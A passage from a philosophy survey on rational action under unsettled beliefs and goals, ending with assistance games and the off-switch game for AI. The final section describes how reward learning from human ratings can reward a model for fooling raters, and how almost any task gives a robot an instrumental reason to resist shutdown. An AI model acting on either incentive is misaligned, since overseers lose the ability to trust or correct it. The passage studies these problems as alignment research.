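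The premise that people who gather information are inquiring has exceptions. A doctor who is convinced of her diagnosis may order a test to persuade a sceptical colleague, and Friedman's norm allows this. But the doctor in the example is trying to find out what is wrong with her patient, so this exception doesn't explain why her action is rational.

### Believing something and checking it anyway

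People often say they believe things that they admit they haven't settled. In *Unsettled Belief*, Beddor describes Abby, who takes a taxi to the airport. When the driver asks which terminal she needs, she replies that she believes it is terminal 7 but isn't sure, and looks it up on her phone. Many philosophers hold that believing something means being disposed to act and reason as if it were certain. Abby isn't disposed to do that, or she would tell the driver to go to terminal 7 without checking.

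In a note on similar remarks, Friedman suggests that "I believe" may work as a hedge, and points out that "let me check" announces an action rather than a state of curiosity. Beddor answers the point about hedging by putting the remark in the third person. Someone else can say that Abby believes her flight leaves from terminal 7 but isn't sure, and that speaker is describing Abby's state of mind, not hedging.

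Another defence is that such reports are loose talk, like saying it's three o'clock at 3:01. Beddor replies that people can't openly admit the falsehood in loose talk. It makes no sense to say "it's 3:00, but really it's 3:01", whereas "I believe it, but I'm not sure" is ordinary.

If he is right, the doctor can believe that her patient has an infection while still trying to find out. But this belief does little to justify treating the patient. It is too weak to lead her to take the infection for granted, since she is still checking the patient's temperature. To explain why she both gives the drug and keeps checking, we have to mention how confident she is that the patient has an infection.

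### Acting on credences alone

Under expected utility theory, the doctor needs only credences and preferences to act rationally, so the premise that rational action rests on settled attitudes is false. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, giving the antibiotic now is worth +10 if the patient has an infection and −5 if not. If her credence in an infection is 0.6, the expected utility of giving it is 6 − 2 = 4, so she should give it, even before counting what she might learn.

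Schwarz objects to the knowledge norm on similar grounds. People often have to choose without knowing which option is best, and all they can reasonably do is pick one with a good chance of success and few drawbacks. He would not blame them if that choice turned out badly.

Credences also explain what is wrong with selling the lottery ticket. A 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $5,000 is worth 50 cents, so one cent is a poor price whatever the seller knows. The risky operation is harder to explain, because the doctor chose the option with the highest expected utility and still reasoned badly. A defender of credences can say that she reasoned as if the risk of death were zero, when her own credence in it was higher. But this defence requires a theory of good reasoning as well as a ranking of actions.

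A more serious difficulty is that people can't reason with credences about everything. Beddor quotes Ross and Schroeder's argument that an agent with infinite cognitive resources would not need outright beliefs, but that limited agents need them to narrow down the possibilities they consider. The doctor can act on her credence about the infection only by treating many other questions as settled. She doesn't calculate the probability that the pharmacy filled the bottle with the wrong drug, or that the thermometer is broken.

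### Settling a different question

Hawthorne and Stanley can accept all three premises and still deny the conclusion, because even if an action must rest on something settled, that need not be an answer to the open question. In their example, a driver reaches a fork in the road and thinks her restaurant is probably on the left. She may not use "the restaurant is on the left" as her reason for turning left, because she doesn't know that it is. But if she knows that it is *more likely* to be on the left, she may use that as her reason.

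"Likely" here means likely given everything the driver knows. She doesn't have to think about probabilities, though. If three of the five people she asked pointed left, she can use that fact as her reason.

Suppose a doctor doesn't know whether her patient has an infection, but knows that most patients with these symptoms have one and that the antibiotic is fairly safe. These facts give her a different reason to treat the patient than a diagnosis would, and they support different behaviour. Hawthorne and Stanley observe that someone who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella on a walk, whereas someone who believes it will rain may cancel the walk. Similarly, the doctor has reason to give the antibiotic and watch for a response, whereas if she knew that the patient had an infection, she would give the antibiotic and have no reason to investigate other causes.

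Known probabilities therefore explain the treatment's role in gathering information better than a known diagnosis could. On Hawthorne and Stanley's theory, anything an agent knows has a probability of 1, so testing whether it is true would not be useful to her. They apply this to someone who knows he turned off the coffee pot but feels anxious after leaving the house. They suggest that he should not go back to check, although they would excuse him if he did.

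The same theory seems to imply that people should bet on anything they know at any odds, however terrible the consequences of being wrong. One reply is that knowledge may disappear when the stakes rise. A doctor might then know that a patient has no allergies when prescribing a skin cream, but not when prescribing a drug that could kill someone with an allergy. In the second case, checking would have value again.

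### Acting in the middle of deliberation

The doctor may also have to act before she has worked out what her existing evidence supports. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel distinguishes two parts of inquiry, collecting information and deliberating about what it shows. An attitude is *terminal* if it concludes a stretch of deliberation, and *transitional* if a person holds it before reaching that conclusion.

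In one of her examples, a murderer named Manny frames Fred. After a first look at the evidence, Detective Fletcher has a transitional confidence of 90% that Fred is guilty. She then examines the evidence more carefully, notices that parts of it don't fit together, and ends with a terminal confidence of 2%. In another version, she finishes examining the evidence 50% confident that Fred was framed, so she goes back to the murder scene to find out.

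In the second version, Fletcher's 50% credence is terminal because she has finished deliberating about the evidence she has, but her inquiry continues. This suggests that the original puzzle uses "settled" in two senses. To act, an agent may need only a settled view of what her evidence supports, which she can have while the question itself remains open. On this view, the doctor can act on her credence of 0.6 if she has read the patient's notes and thought them through.

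Sometimes an agent has to act before finishing its inquiry. In one of Staffel's examples, a logic student named Una has to say whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true in every possible case. She writes out a truth table and becomes 80% confident that it is. She starts a proof to check, runs out of time, and writes "tautology" on the test. Staffel thinks that people are generally reluctant to act on transitional attitudes, the ones they hold before they finish deliberating, but will do so if they run out of time or get stuck. Similarly, a doctor whose patient suddenly collapses may have to choose a drug after reading half the notes.

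*Suspension in Inquiry* (Staffel, 2024) sets out when a transitional attitude is rational "pro tem", or for the time being. The agent must be using a permissible method to answer the question, so she can't use astrology to solve a murder. The attitude must also fit the evidence she has considered so far and the way she has considered it. Suppose Fletcher's evidence already points to the gardener, but she would need another couple of hours of thought to see this. It seems reasonable for her to remain undecided for now. Standard theories can't explain why, because on those theories the rationality of an attitude depends on all the evidence a person has, including evidence whose significance she has not yet worked out.

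Staffel rejects the rival explanation that thinking gives Fletcher new evidence, which would let standard theories apply. She argues that this explanation either leads to a vicious regress or fails to cover the relevant cases. Her book *Unfinished business* (Staffel 2025) applies the theory of transitional attitudes more widely, to subjects such as criminal verdicts and the search for mathematical proofs, and draws on cognitive science as well as philosophy.

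The doctor can use the pro tem standard to judge whether her half-formed opinion is reasonable, but not whether to act on it. She still has to judge whether reading the rest of the notes is worth another ten minutes.

### Taking something for granted for a purpose

People can also act on things they don't believe. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical reasoning relies partly on *acceptance*, which means taking a claim for granted in a particular context. A person can reasonably accept a claim in one context and not in another. Acceptance guides what the person does, so it is more than supposing a claim for the sake of argument or pretending it is true.

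This fits into Bratman's broader theory of planning, in which people make partial plans because they have limited time and attention and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. These plans narrow the options they go on to consider. The doctor can take the infection for granted when she chooses a dose, instructs the nurses and arranges a bed, which saves her from reopening the diagnosis at every step. She shouldn't do so when she decides whether to cancel the remaining tests.

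On this view, an agent can act on claims that it accepts for a particular purpose but does not believe. The hard part is deciding which claims to accept for which decisions. When a doctor is choosing a dose, it seems reasonable to accept that the patient has an infection, because this is likely and a mistake would do limited harm. Accepting the same claim when deciding whether to stop testing could leave a serious disease untreated. The doctor therefore needs some idea of the probabilities and stakes to know when acceptance is safe.

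Other attitudes help to direct an inquiry. In *Provisional attitudes*, Palmira traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who described a provisional judgement that people make before investigating a question thoroughly. Palmira proposes an attitude he calls *hypothesis*. Someone who hypothesises that a claim is true leans towards it, tries to settle the question in its favour, and uses it in working out how to inquire. Hypothesising can be rational even if the evidence doesn't support the claim, as long as it is the best feasible way to make progress.

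The theory suits a doctor choosing between harmless tests. She may test for an unlikely disease first because the test is quick. But a drug can harm the patient, so a hypothesis being useful to investigate is not enough to justify prescribing one. The drug must also be a reasonable treatment.

### When it is doubtful whether finding out is worthwhile

The doctor doesn't know what is wrong with the patient, and she may also doubt that starting the antibiotic and watching the fever is a good way to find out. The drug might hide symptoms that would have revealed the inflammatory disease. If she must first find out whether the trial treatment is worthwhile, she needs a basis for that inquiry too, and so on. This regress is a problem for a natural reply to the original puzzle, that she has at least settled that it is worthwhile to find out.

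The regress often stops immediately, because people don't have to investigate every belief they rely on. The doctor already knows that a thermometer is worth looking at. But a settled belief can become unsettled. In an example from Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, Claire and Mallory split a lunch bill. Claire works out that they each owe $25, and Mallory gets $27. Claire is right, but once she learns of the disagreement, she can't treat her answer as final until she has checked it. Similarly, if a colleague reminded the doctor that she makes mistakes at the end of a night shift, her view that the treatment is worth trying would become transitional again while the patient was still waiting.

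Hawthorne and Stanley consider a man who rushes out with an umbrella because he has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain. He has had no time to learn how likely rain is given what he knows. They accept that he violates a norm of rational action, but think he has an excuse. They compare him to someone with inconsistent beliefs who, under attack by an axe murderer, understandably doesn't stop to sort them out.

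This is hard to accept in the doctor's case. If she made the best decision she could in the time she had, it is odd to say that she needs an excuse. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* observes that the principle is controversial perhaps mainly because it allows nothing short of knowledge to warrant acting on something. In response to a related objection, Hawthorne and Stanley argue that every theory faces cases like this, because people can also be wrong about their own credences. That is true, but a theory on which people act on their credences doesn't require them to know what those credences are, so it doesn't start the regress.

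An agent can also treat the value of finding out as one more uncertain quantity. Consider the robot that can phone its owner about the box of papers. Asking is worth 3.2 if the owner's answers are right 80% of the time and nothing if they are right 60% of the time. Suppose the robot thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. Overall, it should then expect an answer to be right 70% of the time. With probability 0.49 the owner wants the papers gone and says so, and with probability 0.09 the owner wants them kept but says they can go. Asking is therefore worth

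$$0.49 \times 10 - 0.09 \times 40 = 4.9 - 3.6 = 1.3.$$

The robot should call if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 1.3, even though it doesn't know whether the call is worth anything. If it could first find out how reliable the owner is, its expected reward would be 1.6, the average of 3.2 and 0. Finding this out therefore adds only 0.3 if the call is free.

The robot could question that check too, but it cannot profitably keep checking forever. Perfect information about what the owner wants is worth 7, so no series of checks can be worth more than that. If each check lowers the payoff by 0.1, more than 70 checks would lose more than they could gain. At some point, the robot has to act on credences it has not checked. This ends the regress, but only by giving up the requirement that the agent base every action on something it has settled.

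### Whether norms of inquiry are epistemic or practical

The doctor weighs side effects and lost time when she decides whether to find out more, so the decision looks practical. Many philosophers think it is entirely practical or moral. Flores and Woodard explain in *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* that, on the orthodox view, *epistemic* norms, the norms of good believing, cover only how people respond to evidence they already have. Brian Hedden, for example, remarks that rationality doesn't require anyone to spend the rest of their days reading Wikipedia.

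Flores and Woodard reject this view. They argue that gathering evidence isn't very different from responding to it. Both can take effort, and people are sometimes less sure what evidence they have than where they could get more. They also argue from how people criticize each other. In one example, Claire gets all her nutrition news from one unreliable website, which tells her to put coconut oil in her coffee, and this happens to be good advice. In another, Gabe repeats a statistic about jobs from an out-of-date magazine in his therapist's office. People who learn where Claire and Gabe get their information trust them less as sources, which Flores and Woodard take as a sign that the two have broken an epistemic norm. They note that work on Good's theorem doesn't establish such norms, because it tends to defend gathering evidence as a means to the agent's goals.

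McWilliams argues in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire* that the orthodox view already implies some duties to inquire. For example, if a patient's notes are complicated, the doctor has to reflect on them to believe what they support, and reflection can be a way of gathering evidence.

But the demands of inquiry can conflict with the usual norms of belief. In later work, Friedman points out that a successful inquirer may have to ignore much of her evidence for a while. A doctor counting a patient's pulse for a minute, for instance, must disregard most of what she could learn from the rest of the room. Fleisher tries to reconcile the two kinds of norm by treating epistemic norms as the internal rules of social practices that pursue values such as truth and knowledge.

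David Thorstad defends the practical side in his book *Inquiry under Bounds*. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* and the exchange that follows it, he holds that people should inquire in whatever way is best overall, given their limited time, memory and attention. Knowledge and understanding help make an inquiry valuable, so there can be epistemic reasons to inquire. But he denies that there is good reason to recognise a separate, epistemic sense in which an inquiry is rational. People look up the weather because they are planning a picnic, for example, and criticise research into conspiracy theories as a waste of time.

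Alexandra Peláez replies in the Syndicate symposium that research into a conspiracy theory can be done well or badly even if it is a waste of time. Similarly, someone choosing a cereal who starts comparing scissors has gone wrong as an inquirer, whatever the practical consequences. Thorstad answers that choosing a cereal is a practical inquiry, so any internal standards it has need not be epistemic.

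Another contributor, Z Quanbeck, objects that Thorstad's standard is too demanding. Almost everyone could be finding out something more useful, so almost every inquiry would count as irrational. A separate epistemic standard would let us say that many of these inquiries are still rational in one important way. Thorstad replies that extra standards could demand more sacrifices. For example, an epistemic standard could require him to read philosophy while brushing his teeth, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did, because he would learn more, even though he would prefer not to.

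The two sides will usually agree about what the doctor should do. If a painful test would satisfy her curiosity but could not change the treatment, Thorstad can say that it isn't worth the pain, and Flores and Woodard can agree because they allow practical considerations to override epistemic duties. Thorstad can also easily criticise a doctor who guesses a diagnosis and happens to be right, because her carelessness put the patient at risk. Claire's coffee is a harder case for him, since very little depends on it. He could say that people who trust her less are sensibly treating her as an unreliable source, and that this doesn't show she broke any rule.

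## Acting for a goal one has not yet settled on

The doctor with the feverish patient is unsure of the diagnosis, but she knows her goal is to make the patient well. Other people start acting before they have decided what they want. A couple may save for a deposit while still wondering whether to buy a house, and if they don't yet want a house, it is hard to say what the saving is for.

### Goals that a person has not accepted

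Muñoz (2017), in *Thinking, Acting, Considering*, uses cases like this to argue against what he calls the *acceptance requirement*, which says that a goal can be a person's reason for acting only if the person accepts it. A person accepts a goal if they want it, intend it, or see something good or obligatory about it. (This differs from accepting a claim in Bratman's sense, which means taking it for granted.) The requirement helps separate deliberate actions from processes that merely serve a purpose. For example, pupils widen in dim light so that more light reaches the retina, but people don't widen them for that reason.

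Philosophers with otherwise different views hold versions of the requirement. Donald Davidson, who explained actions by desires and beliefs, thought that a reason explains an action only if it shows what the agent wanted, valued or thought obligatory about the action. Talbot Brewer, an Aristotelian, thinks that an agent must see something good in the result or in the effort to achieve it. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, holds a more demanding version, on which people act only if they will an end, and the means to it, as a law that would hold for anyone.

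Muñoz's main counterexample is Leona, who is considering a job at Goldman Sachs. She knows what the job would be like, including its salary, status and effects on the country, but her political views make her unsure whether such a career is desirable. She will lose the chance if she misses today's interview, so she goes. Muñoz thinks the job is her goal in going, even though she doesn't want it. She doesn't want *not* to have it either, and she isn't indifferent. She has suspended her desires about the job, much as people can suspend judgement about a claim.

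A critic may suspect that Leona is missing facts, or that something about the job attracts her after all. Muñoz's second example is less open to this objection. David, an artist, has until tomorrow to choose between two sculptures for an exhibition. They are alike except that he made the second with an experimental technique. He is sure audiences won't care much about the difference, but he cares, and he can't decide whether the technique is a gimmick or a good idea. When the organisers ask him to commit to the second sculpture, he requests another day because he is considering the first.

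### Doubt about a desire and doubt in a desire

Muñoz thinks Leona has something like doubt *in* her desires, meaning she knows that she feels undecided about the job. One might instead say that she doesn't know whether she wants it. She would then have doubt *about* her desires, like Hadfield-Menell's coffee drinker, who has a fixed taste but hasn't discovered it yet.

He illustrates the difference with two people who might want soup. One can't tell what he wants, but a guru he trusts says there is a 0.7 probability that he would enjoy a tomato bisque. The other has a tentative desire for soup, of degree 0.7. A better guru could help the first person, but the second has nothing to find out, and the desire itself has to strengthen or fade.

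A tentative desire need not be weak. Muñoz describes having made up his mind to drink a light roast coffee in the afternoon, although he would switch if the dark roast became 50 cents cheaper. Leona, by contrast, hasn't made up her mind, yet she might go to the interview even if she loathed interviews. Muñoz suggests that a range such as −0.25 to +0.25, partly against and partly for, might represent her attitude better than a small positive number.

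### Whether Leona only wants to keep her options open

The most common objection Muñoz hears to this case is that Leona does accept a goal, which is to keep her options open. He agrees that she wants this, but denies that she wants it for its own sake. If she decides against the job, she will stop caring whether she could have had it. If she decides in favour, she will care about the option only as a means to the job. Her interest in the option therefore seems to depend on her interest in the job, and her interest in the job still helps to explain why she goes.

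This is a good reason to think that the option is not her ultimate goal, but a weaker reason to think that the job is. If Leona ultimately wants to choose her career well, the option would matter to her while she was undecided and stop mattering once she had ruled out the job, which is the pattern Muñoz describes. The economics of option value explains her behaviour in the same way. The owner of a forest can have good reason to leave it untouched for now without yet wanting either to log it or to preserve it forever. David's request has a similar explanation, since he presumably wants to exhibit the better sculpture.

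Muñoz grants that Leona probably has some larger goal of this kind, but he doubts that everyone must. He imagines a saint who no longer feels committed to serving her deity but still goes to church, guided by the thought that a life of service might yet be for her. Service was her grandest goal, so it is hard to name a larger one behind it. A defender of the acceptance requirement could answer that seeing service as possibly worthwhile is already a weak way of seeing it as good. Muñoz's case then depends on his claim that tentative approval differs in kind from weak approval. He convincingly answers the claim that Leona wants only the option, but to refute the acceptance requirement he needs people like the saint, who are rarer and harder to describe with confidence.

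Kieran Setiya suggested saving the requirement another way, by taking Leona's reason to be simply that she is considering the job. Muñoz replies that this would make her oddly self-absorbed, as if her own thoughts made the interview worth attending. He also imagines that she decides to take the job and has to attend a second interview as a formality. Her goal would then plainly be the job, and it seems unlikely that she would have switched to a different kind of reason. More probably, she would have been warming to the same goal all along.

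If that is right, people sometimes begin to act before they finish deliberating. Leona's interest in the job resembles one of Staffel's transitional attitudes, except that it concerns a goal. The interview may help her make up her mind.

### Discovering an aim by acting

Leona can name the job she is considering, but someone who starts sorting a dead parent's papers may not know until halfway through whether she is clearing a cupboard or putting together a family history. Dyck (2024) argues in *Inquiry in Action* that people can act intentionally without a clear intention beforehand. They may start from a problem they can't yet describe adequately and discover what the action requires by working on it. He adds that people who carry out a clear plan while ignoring feedback that might transform it can fall short of full agency.

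It is puzzling how anyone could control such an action. Unlike a rifle shooter, who can compare each shot with the target, a poet has no finished line to compare with a draft. Murayama (2023), in *意図を明確化するとはどういうことか* ("What is it to clarify an intention?"), takes an answer from an older paper by Tomas. The poet can't describe the right line but can tell when a line is wrong and revise it. People do the same in conversation when they take back a sentence because it wasn't what they meant.

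The philosopher Paul Katsafanas has argued, against a related account, that a novelist may simply intend to write a good novel and be satisfied with the result. Murayama agrees that some creative work is like this. A translator who needs a Japanese equivalent for "Breaven", a blend of "bread" and "heaven", will be happy with any good one, so the aim is clear and only the means is missing. By contrast, someone with a word on the tip of their tongue is looking for one particular word but can't say which.

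This last example fits a hidden goal better than an unformed one. The word is presumably already in the speaker's memory, and a friend could assign probabilities to the likely candidates. Murayama's other cases are harder to treat this way. One artist began work after an unsettling visit to Morecambe Bay. She didn't understand what had affected her, and she judged each version partly by whether it felt right. The finished picture may have matched something she already felt, or she may have worked out what she felt by making it.

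Gozli and Dolcini (2018), in *Reaching Into the Unknown*, argue that people who explore are still acting with a goal. Goals, they note, come in levels. A person flips a switch to light a room, and lights the room to read in comfort. Someone who takes an unfamiliar route home controls every turn but may have no specific higher goal, except perhaps to find something interesting. If she comes across an art gallery, she may have a new reason to walk that way tomorrow.

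In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people moved a dot around a screen and felt a stronger sense of agency when they had no target to hit. Wen and colleagues called the version without a target the "no-goal condition", but Gozli and Dolcini reply that the participants still had the smaller goal of controlling the dot.

The walker's exploration goes further than the gambler's because she may end up valuing something she wasn't looking for, while what counts as a payout for the gambler never changes. The doubt about her higher goal remains even if, as a defender of the acceptance requirement could say, she accepts each small goal, such as turning left at the corner. Those small goals don't explain why she is wandering.

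### Experiences that nobody can imagine in advance

Calling something evidence of a preference suggests that the preference already existed. A sip of coffee is evidence of a drinker's taste if the sip doesn't change that taste. During a year at the bank, Leona might discover a preference she already had or form a new one.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied experiences that do both. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it, and *personally transformative* if it greatly changes what they care about or what it is like to be them. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, reserves the term "transformative experience" for those that do both. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, takes the decision to have a first child as her example. Her argument has four premises:

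1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to assign at least approximate values to the important outcomes.
2. People ordinarily decide whether to have a child by asking what it would be like for them, so they need to know the value of that experience.
3. Nobody can know the value of a radically new kind of experience before having it.
4. Having a first child is such an experience.

She concludes that nobody can rationally decide this way, whether they choose to have a child or to remain childless. She doesn't think either choice is wrong. People can choose on other grounds, as farmers once did when they needed more workers.

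Paul supports the third premise with a thought experiment by Frank Jackson about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that beforehand Mary can't tell whether the sight will delight or terrify her, so she has no basis for assigning it a value.

Paul argues that advice from parents doesn't solve the problem, because a description can't convey what having a child is like, just as it can't convey the taste of Vegemite to someone who has never tasted anything similar. The usual rules for choosing without probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help either, because they still require a value for each outcome. A person could instead consult statistics on how satisfied parents are, which Paul found to be mixed and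 often unfavourable to parenthood. But anyone who relied on them alone would have to disregard her own feelings. Paul thinks it would be bizarre for a woman who had always expected children to make her happy to stay childless because of a survey.

Several replies dispute the third premise. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that new experiences resemble familiar ones, and that people can often use these resemblances to form credences about how desirable a new experience would be. Sharadin, in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You’re Expecting*, argues that what an experience is like for someone depends on facts they can learn in advance, including facts about themselves. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes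 no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

These replies seem strong when the only problem is ignorance. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that parenthood would be worth +20 to her and 0.4 that it would be worth −10. Its expected value is 12 − 4 = +8, and she can work this out without being able to imagine either outcome. Paul objects that a label such as "delicious" doesn't specify how intense the experience will be. But the woman can spread her credence over degrees of intensity too.

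Others reject the second premise. Antti Kauppinen, for example, thinks life choices should rest on what is objectively valuable and fits a person's past efforts and commitments. Villiger agrees with Paul on this premise, because the unknown value of the experience might be large enough to outweigh everything else.

Paul's own solution is that people can choose a new life to discover what it is like. Under Good's theorem, evidence is valuable only for the choices it improves, whereas Paul values this discovery even if no further choice depends on it. Few have accepted her solution. Villiger reports the objection that if the unknown experience can outweigh every other value, it can outweigh the value of discovery too. Paul's solution also gives little guidance to someone choosing between two new lives, since both would be discoveries.

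### Choosing for a person who will change

Even perfect predictions of what an experience would be like would not settle whether to choose it if the experience changes what the person values. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire, whose friends and family have all become vampires and say it is wonderful. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that a new vampire would be glad of the change, but it is much less clear that this gives someone who still has human values a reason to become one.

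Krister Bykvist describes the same problem for a career-driven person who expects to become family-oriented after having a child, and who could consult either their present or future self. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised the problem earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she argued in 2006 that big decisions are not subject to rationality because they tend to transform the person who makes them.

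Pettigrew (2018) is more hopeful in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He describes Aneri, who can become either a conservation officer or a police officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. Conservation work leaves some room for self-direction and would suit her as she is, whereas police work leaves very little and would frustrate her. But she expects police training to make her value conformity even more. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

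Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves and taking a weighted average of their values. Suppose the conservation job scores 10 by Aneri's present values, which she would keep if she took it. Police work scores 4 by her present values and 11 by the values she would acquire. If her present and future selves count equally, police work averages 7.5, so she should choose conservation. She should join the police only if her present self has less than one seventh of the weight.

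These weights represent how much each of Aneri's selves should count, rather than her credences. Even if she knew exactly how her values would change, she would still have to choose the weights. Like the robot whose two owners disagree about the box, she would have nothing left to find out. She can use Pettigrew's method to combine the values of her selves, but the result depends on weights that she cannot learn from any experience of police work.

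In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard thinks people often acquire new values by working towards them over a long period, a process she calls *aspiration*. She doubts that they usually do so by making one big decision. A student might take a music course because she wants to learn to appreciate classical music. She can't yet value the music as a music lover does, but she wants more from the course than a good grade. Callard calls the student's reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value she has only partly grasped. The student regards her present grasp as inadequate and expects the course to improve it.

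An aspirant has already decided that the value is worth acquiring, but Leona has not. Callard can therefore explain how someone pursues a value without fully understanding it, but not whether Leona should start. It is also unclear how an aspirant can distinguish learning to see a value from being talked into one. A cult recruit may also regard his first understanding as inadequate and look up to the person he hopes to become. If he succeeds, he will approve of the result, but that doesn't show the value was worth acquiring, since the vampires would also approve of what they had become.

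### What a credence over goals can represent

If the owner of the papers has a definite wish, the robot's credence of 0.7 that they want the papers gone is about a fact, and a truthful answer to its phone call is worth 7. Suppose instead that the robot thinks the owner is as likely to be undecided as decided, and that if the owner has decided, the chances of "gone" and "keep" are still 0.7 and 0.3. The robot will then hear "gone" with probability 0.35, "keep" with probability 0.15 and "I don't know" with probability 0.5. It shreds the papers only if it hears "gone", so the call is worth 0.35 × 10 = 3.5, half as much as before.

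It is disputed what the robot should think after hearing "I don't know". It could treat 0.7 as a forecast that the owner will eventually want the papers gone. If the owner is sure to decide by the weekend, waiting is then worth 7, minus any loss from the delay. Ordinary decision theory can handle this, and Yoaav Isaacs, another of Paul's critics, similarly regards transformative choices as ordinary choices with a great deal of uncertainty. But the forecast is useful only if the owner's later wish is the right standard, which is what Aneri can't take for granted. (The robot may also influence that wish, as "When the agent can steer what it learns about its goal" explains.)

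The robot could instead treat 0.7 as a measure of how far the owner leans towards getting rid of the papers today. Muñoz suspects that people should discount tentative desires much as they discount uncertain prospects. If the discount were the same, shredding would still be worth −5, because the robot would multiply the same numbers. But better evidence about the owner's present state of mind would only confirm that the owner was undecided, so it would not move the 0.7 towards 0 or 1.

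Either way, the robot assumes the owner will settle on one of the wishes it has already listed. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, whose argument Villiger mentions, see transformative experience as a case of a more general problem, in which an agent becomes aware of possibilities it had not considered. After an evening with the box, the owner might want to frame the letters and send the photographs to a cousin. The robot could assign a credence of 0.1 to "something I haven't thought of", but it would have no reward to multiply that credence by.

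## Agents that must learn another's goal: assistance games and the off-switch

Suppose again that the owner of the papers has a definite wish that the robot does not know. In most of the calculations so far, the owner has only been a source of evidence, but an owner can also plan around the robot. If they know that the robot notices where they leave things, they may place the box to help it draw the right conclusion. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of such situations, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows.

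### How the game works

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trace the assistance-game model to Fern and colleagues' 2014 paper on "hidden-goal" decision problems and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 paper introducing *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. The cooperative version differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to infer a person's reward function by watching them, because the person can help the agent learn it.

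At the start of the game, chance picks the true reward function, labelled $\theta$, from a list of candidates. Only the person sees which one it is. At each step $t$ the person takes an action $a^H_t$ and the robot takes an action $a^R_t$. Both earn the same reward, which depends on the situation $s_t$, the two actions and $\theta$. The best pair of policies, $\pi_H$ for the person and $\pi_R$ for the robot, maximises

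$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The person's policy can depend on $\theta$. The robot's can depend only on the situations and actions it has seen so far.

The robot in this model asks, waits or watches when doing so has the highest expected reward, although nobody programmed it to be cautious. In the example of the papers, it stacks them by the shredder and waits for an objection because that has an expected reward of 5.3, compared with 5 for a phone call that gets a truthful answer but reduces the reward by 2, 0 for leaving the papers and −5 for shredding them at once.

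Looking is worth more if the owner takes the robot into account. Earlier, owners left papers beside the recycling bin 60% of the time if they wanted them gone and 20% of the time if they didn't, so looking where the box stood was worth 1.8. An owner who knows that the robot looks has a reason to put unwanted papers by the bin every time and never to put wanted ones there. The robot then learns from one look whether the owner wants the papers, so looking is worth 7. Researchers call a person who acts to inform the robot *pedagogic*, and a robot that reads the person's actions as deliberate signals *pragmatic*.

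### Learning the goal first and acting on it afterwards

Developers more often separate learning a goal from pursuing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare a model's responses and a program learns a reward function that predicts their preferences. The developers then train the model to score well on that function. Laidlaw and colleagues object that a response can fool the raters, so the method can reward deception. It also favours single responses that raters like, which discourages the model from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the true goal rather than on anyone's opinion of the result, so fooling the person does not increase the reward.

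Separating the two steps wastes information even if every rating is honest. Suppose an owner whose answers are right 80% of the time tells the robot "gone", and the robot then stops learning. Its credence that the owner wants the papers gone is about 0.90, so shredding is worth about 5.2 and it starts the machine. A shout of "stop" would then make no difference, because the robot's reward function is fixed. A robot playing the assistance game would stop, and its plan would be worth about 9.0 if an owner who wanted the papers kept would always shout in time.

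Shah and colleagues compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the 2020 paper showed that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning does. An assistant can carry the papers to the shredder while it waits for an answer, and it needn't ask about tea or coffee when it only has to decide what to do with the box.

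However, assistance games are harder to solve. The robot must plan over everything it might learn, which is usually infeasible to do exactly. It also needs a model of how the person will respond to its actions, which a program that only learns from ratings can do without.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

A machine doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation to resist being turned off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so almost any task gives it a reason to stay on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when uncertainty about the goal would give it a better reason to let a person decide. Their robot has an action in mind whose value to the person, $U$, it does not know. It has three choices:

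1. It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth $U$.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can announce its plan and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, for $U$, or switches it off, for 0.

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait, $\Delta$, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

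$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}.$$

A rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is then better than acting at once, because it avoids the expected losses, and better than switching off, because it keeps the expected gains. The incentive is the smaller of these two advantages:

$$\Delta = \min\{E[\max(U,0)],\; E[\max(-U,0)]\}.$$

Neither term can be negative, so the robot never does worse by waiting. If it thinks the action could be either good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best.

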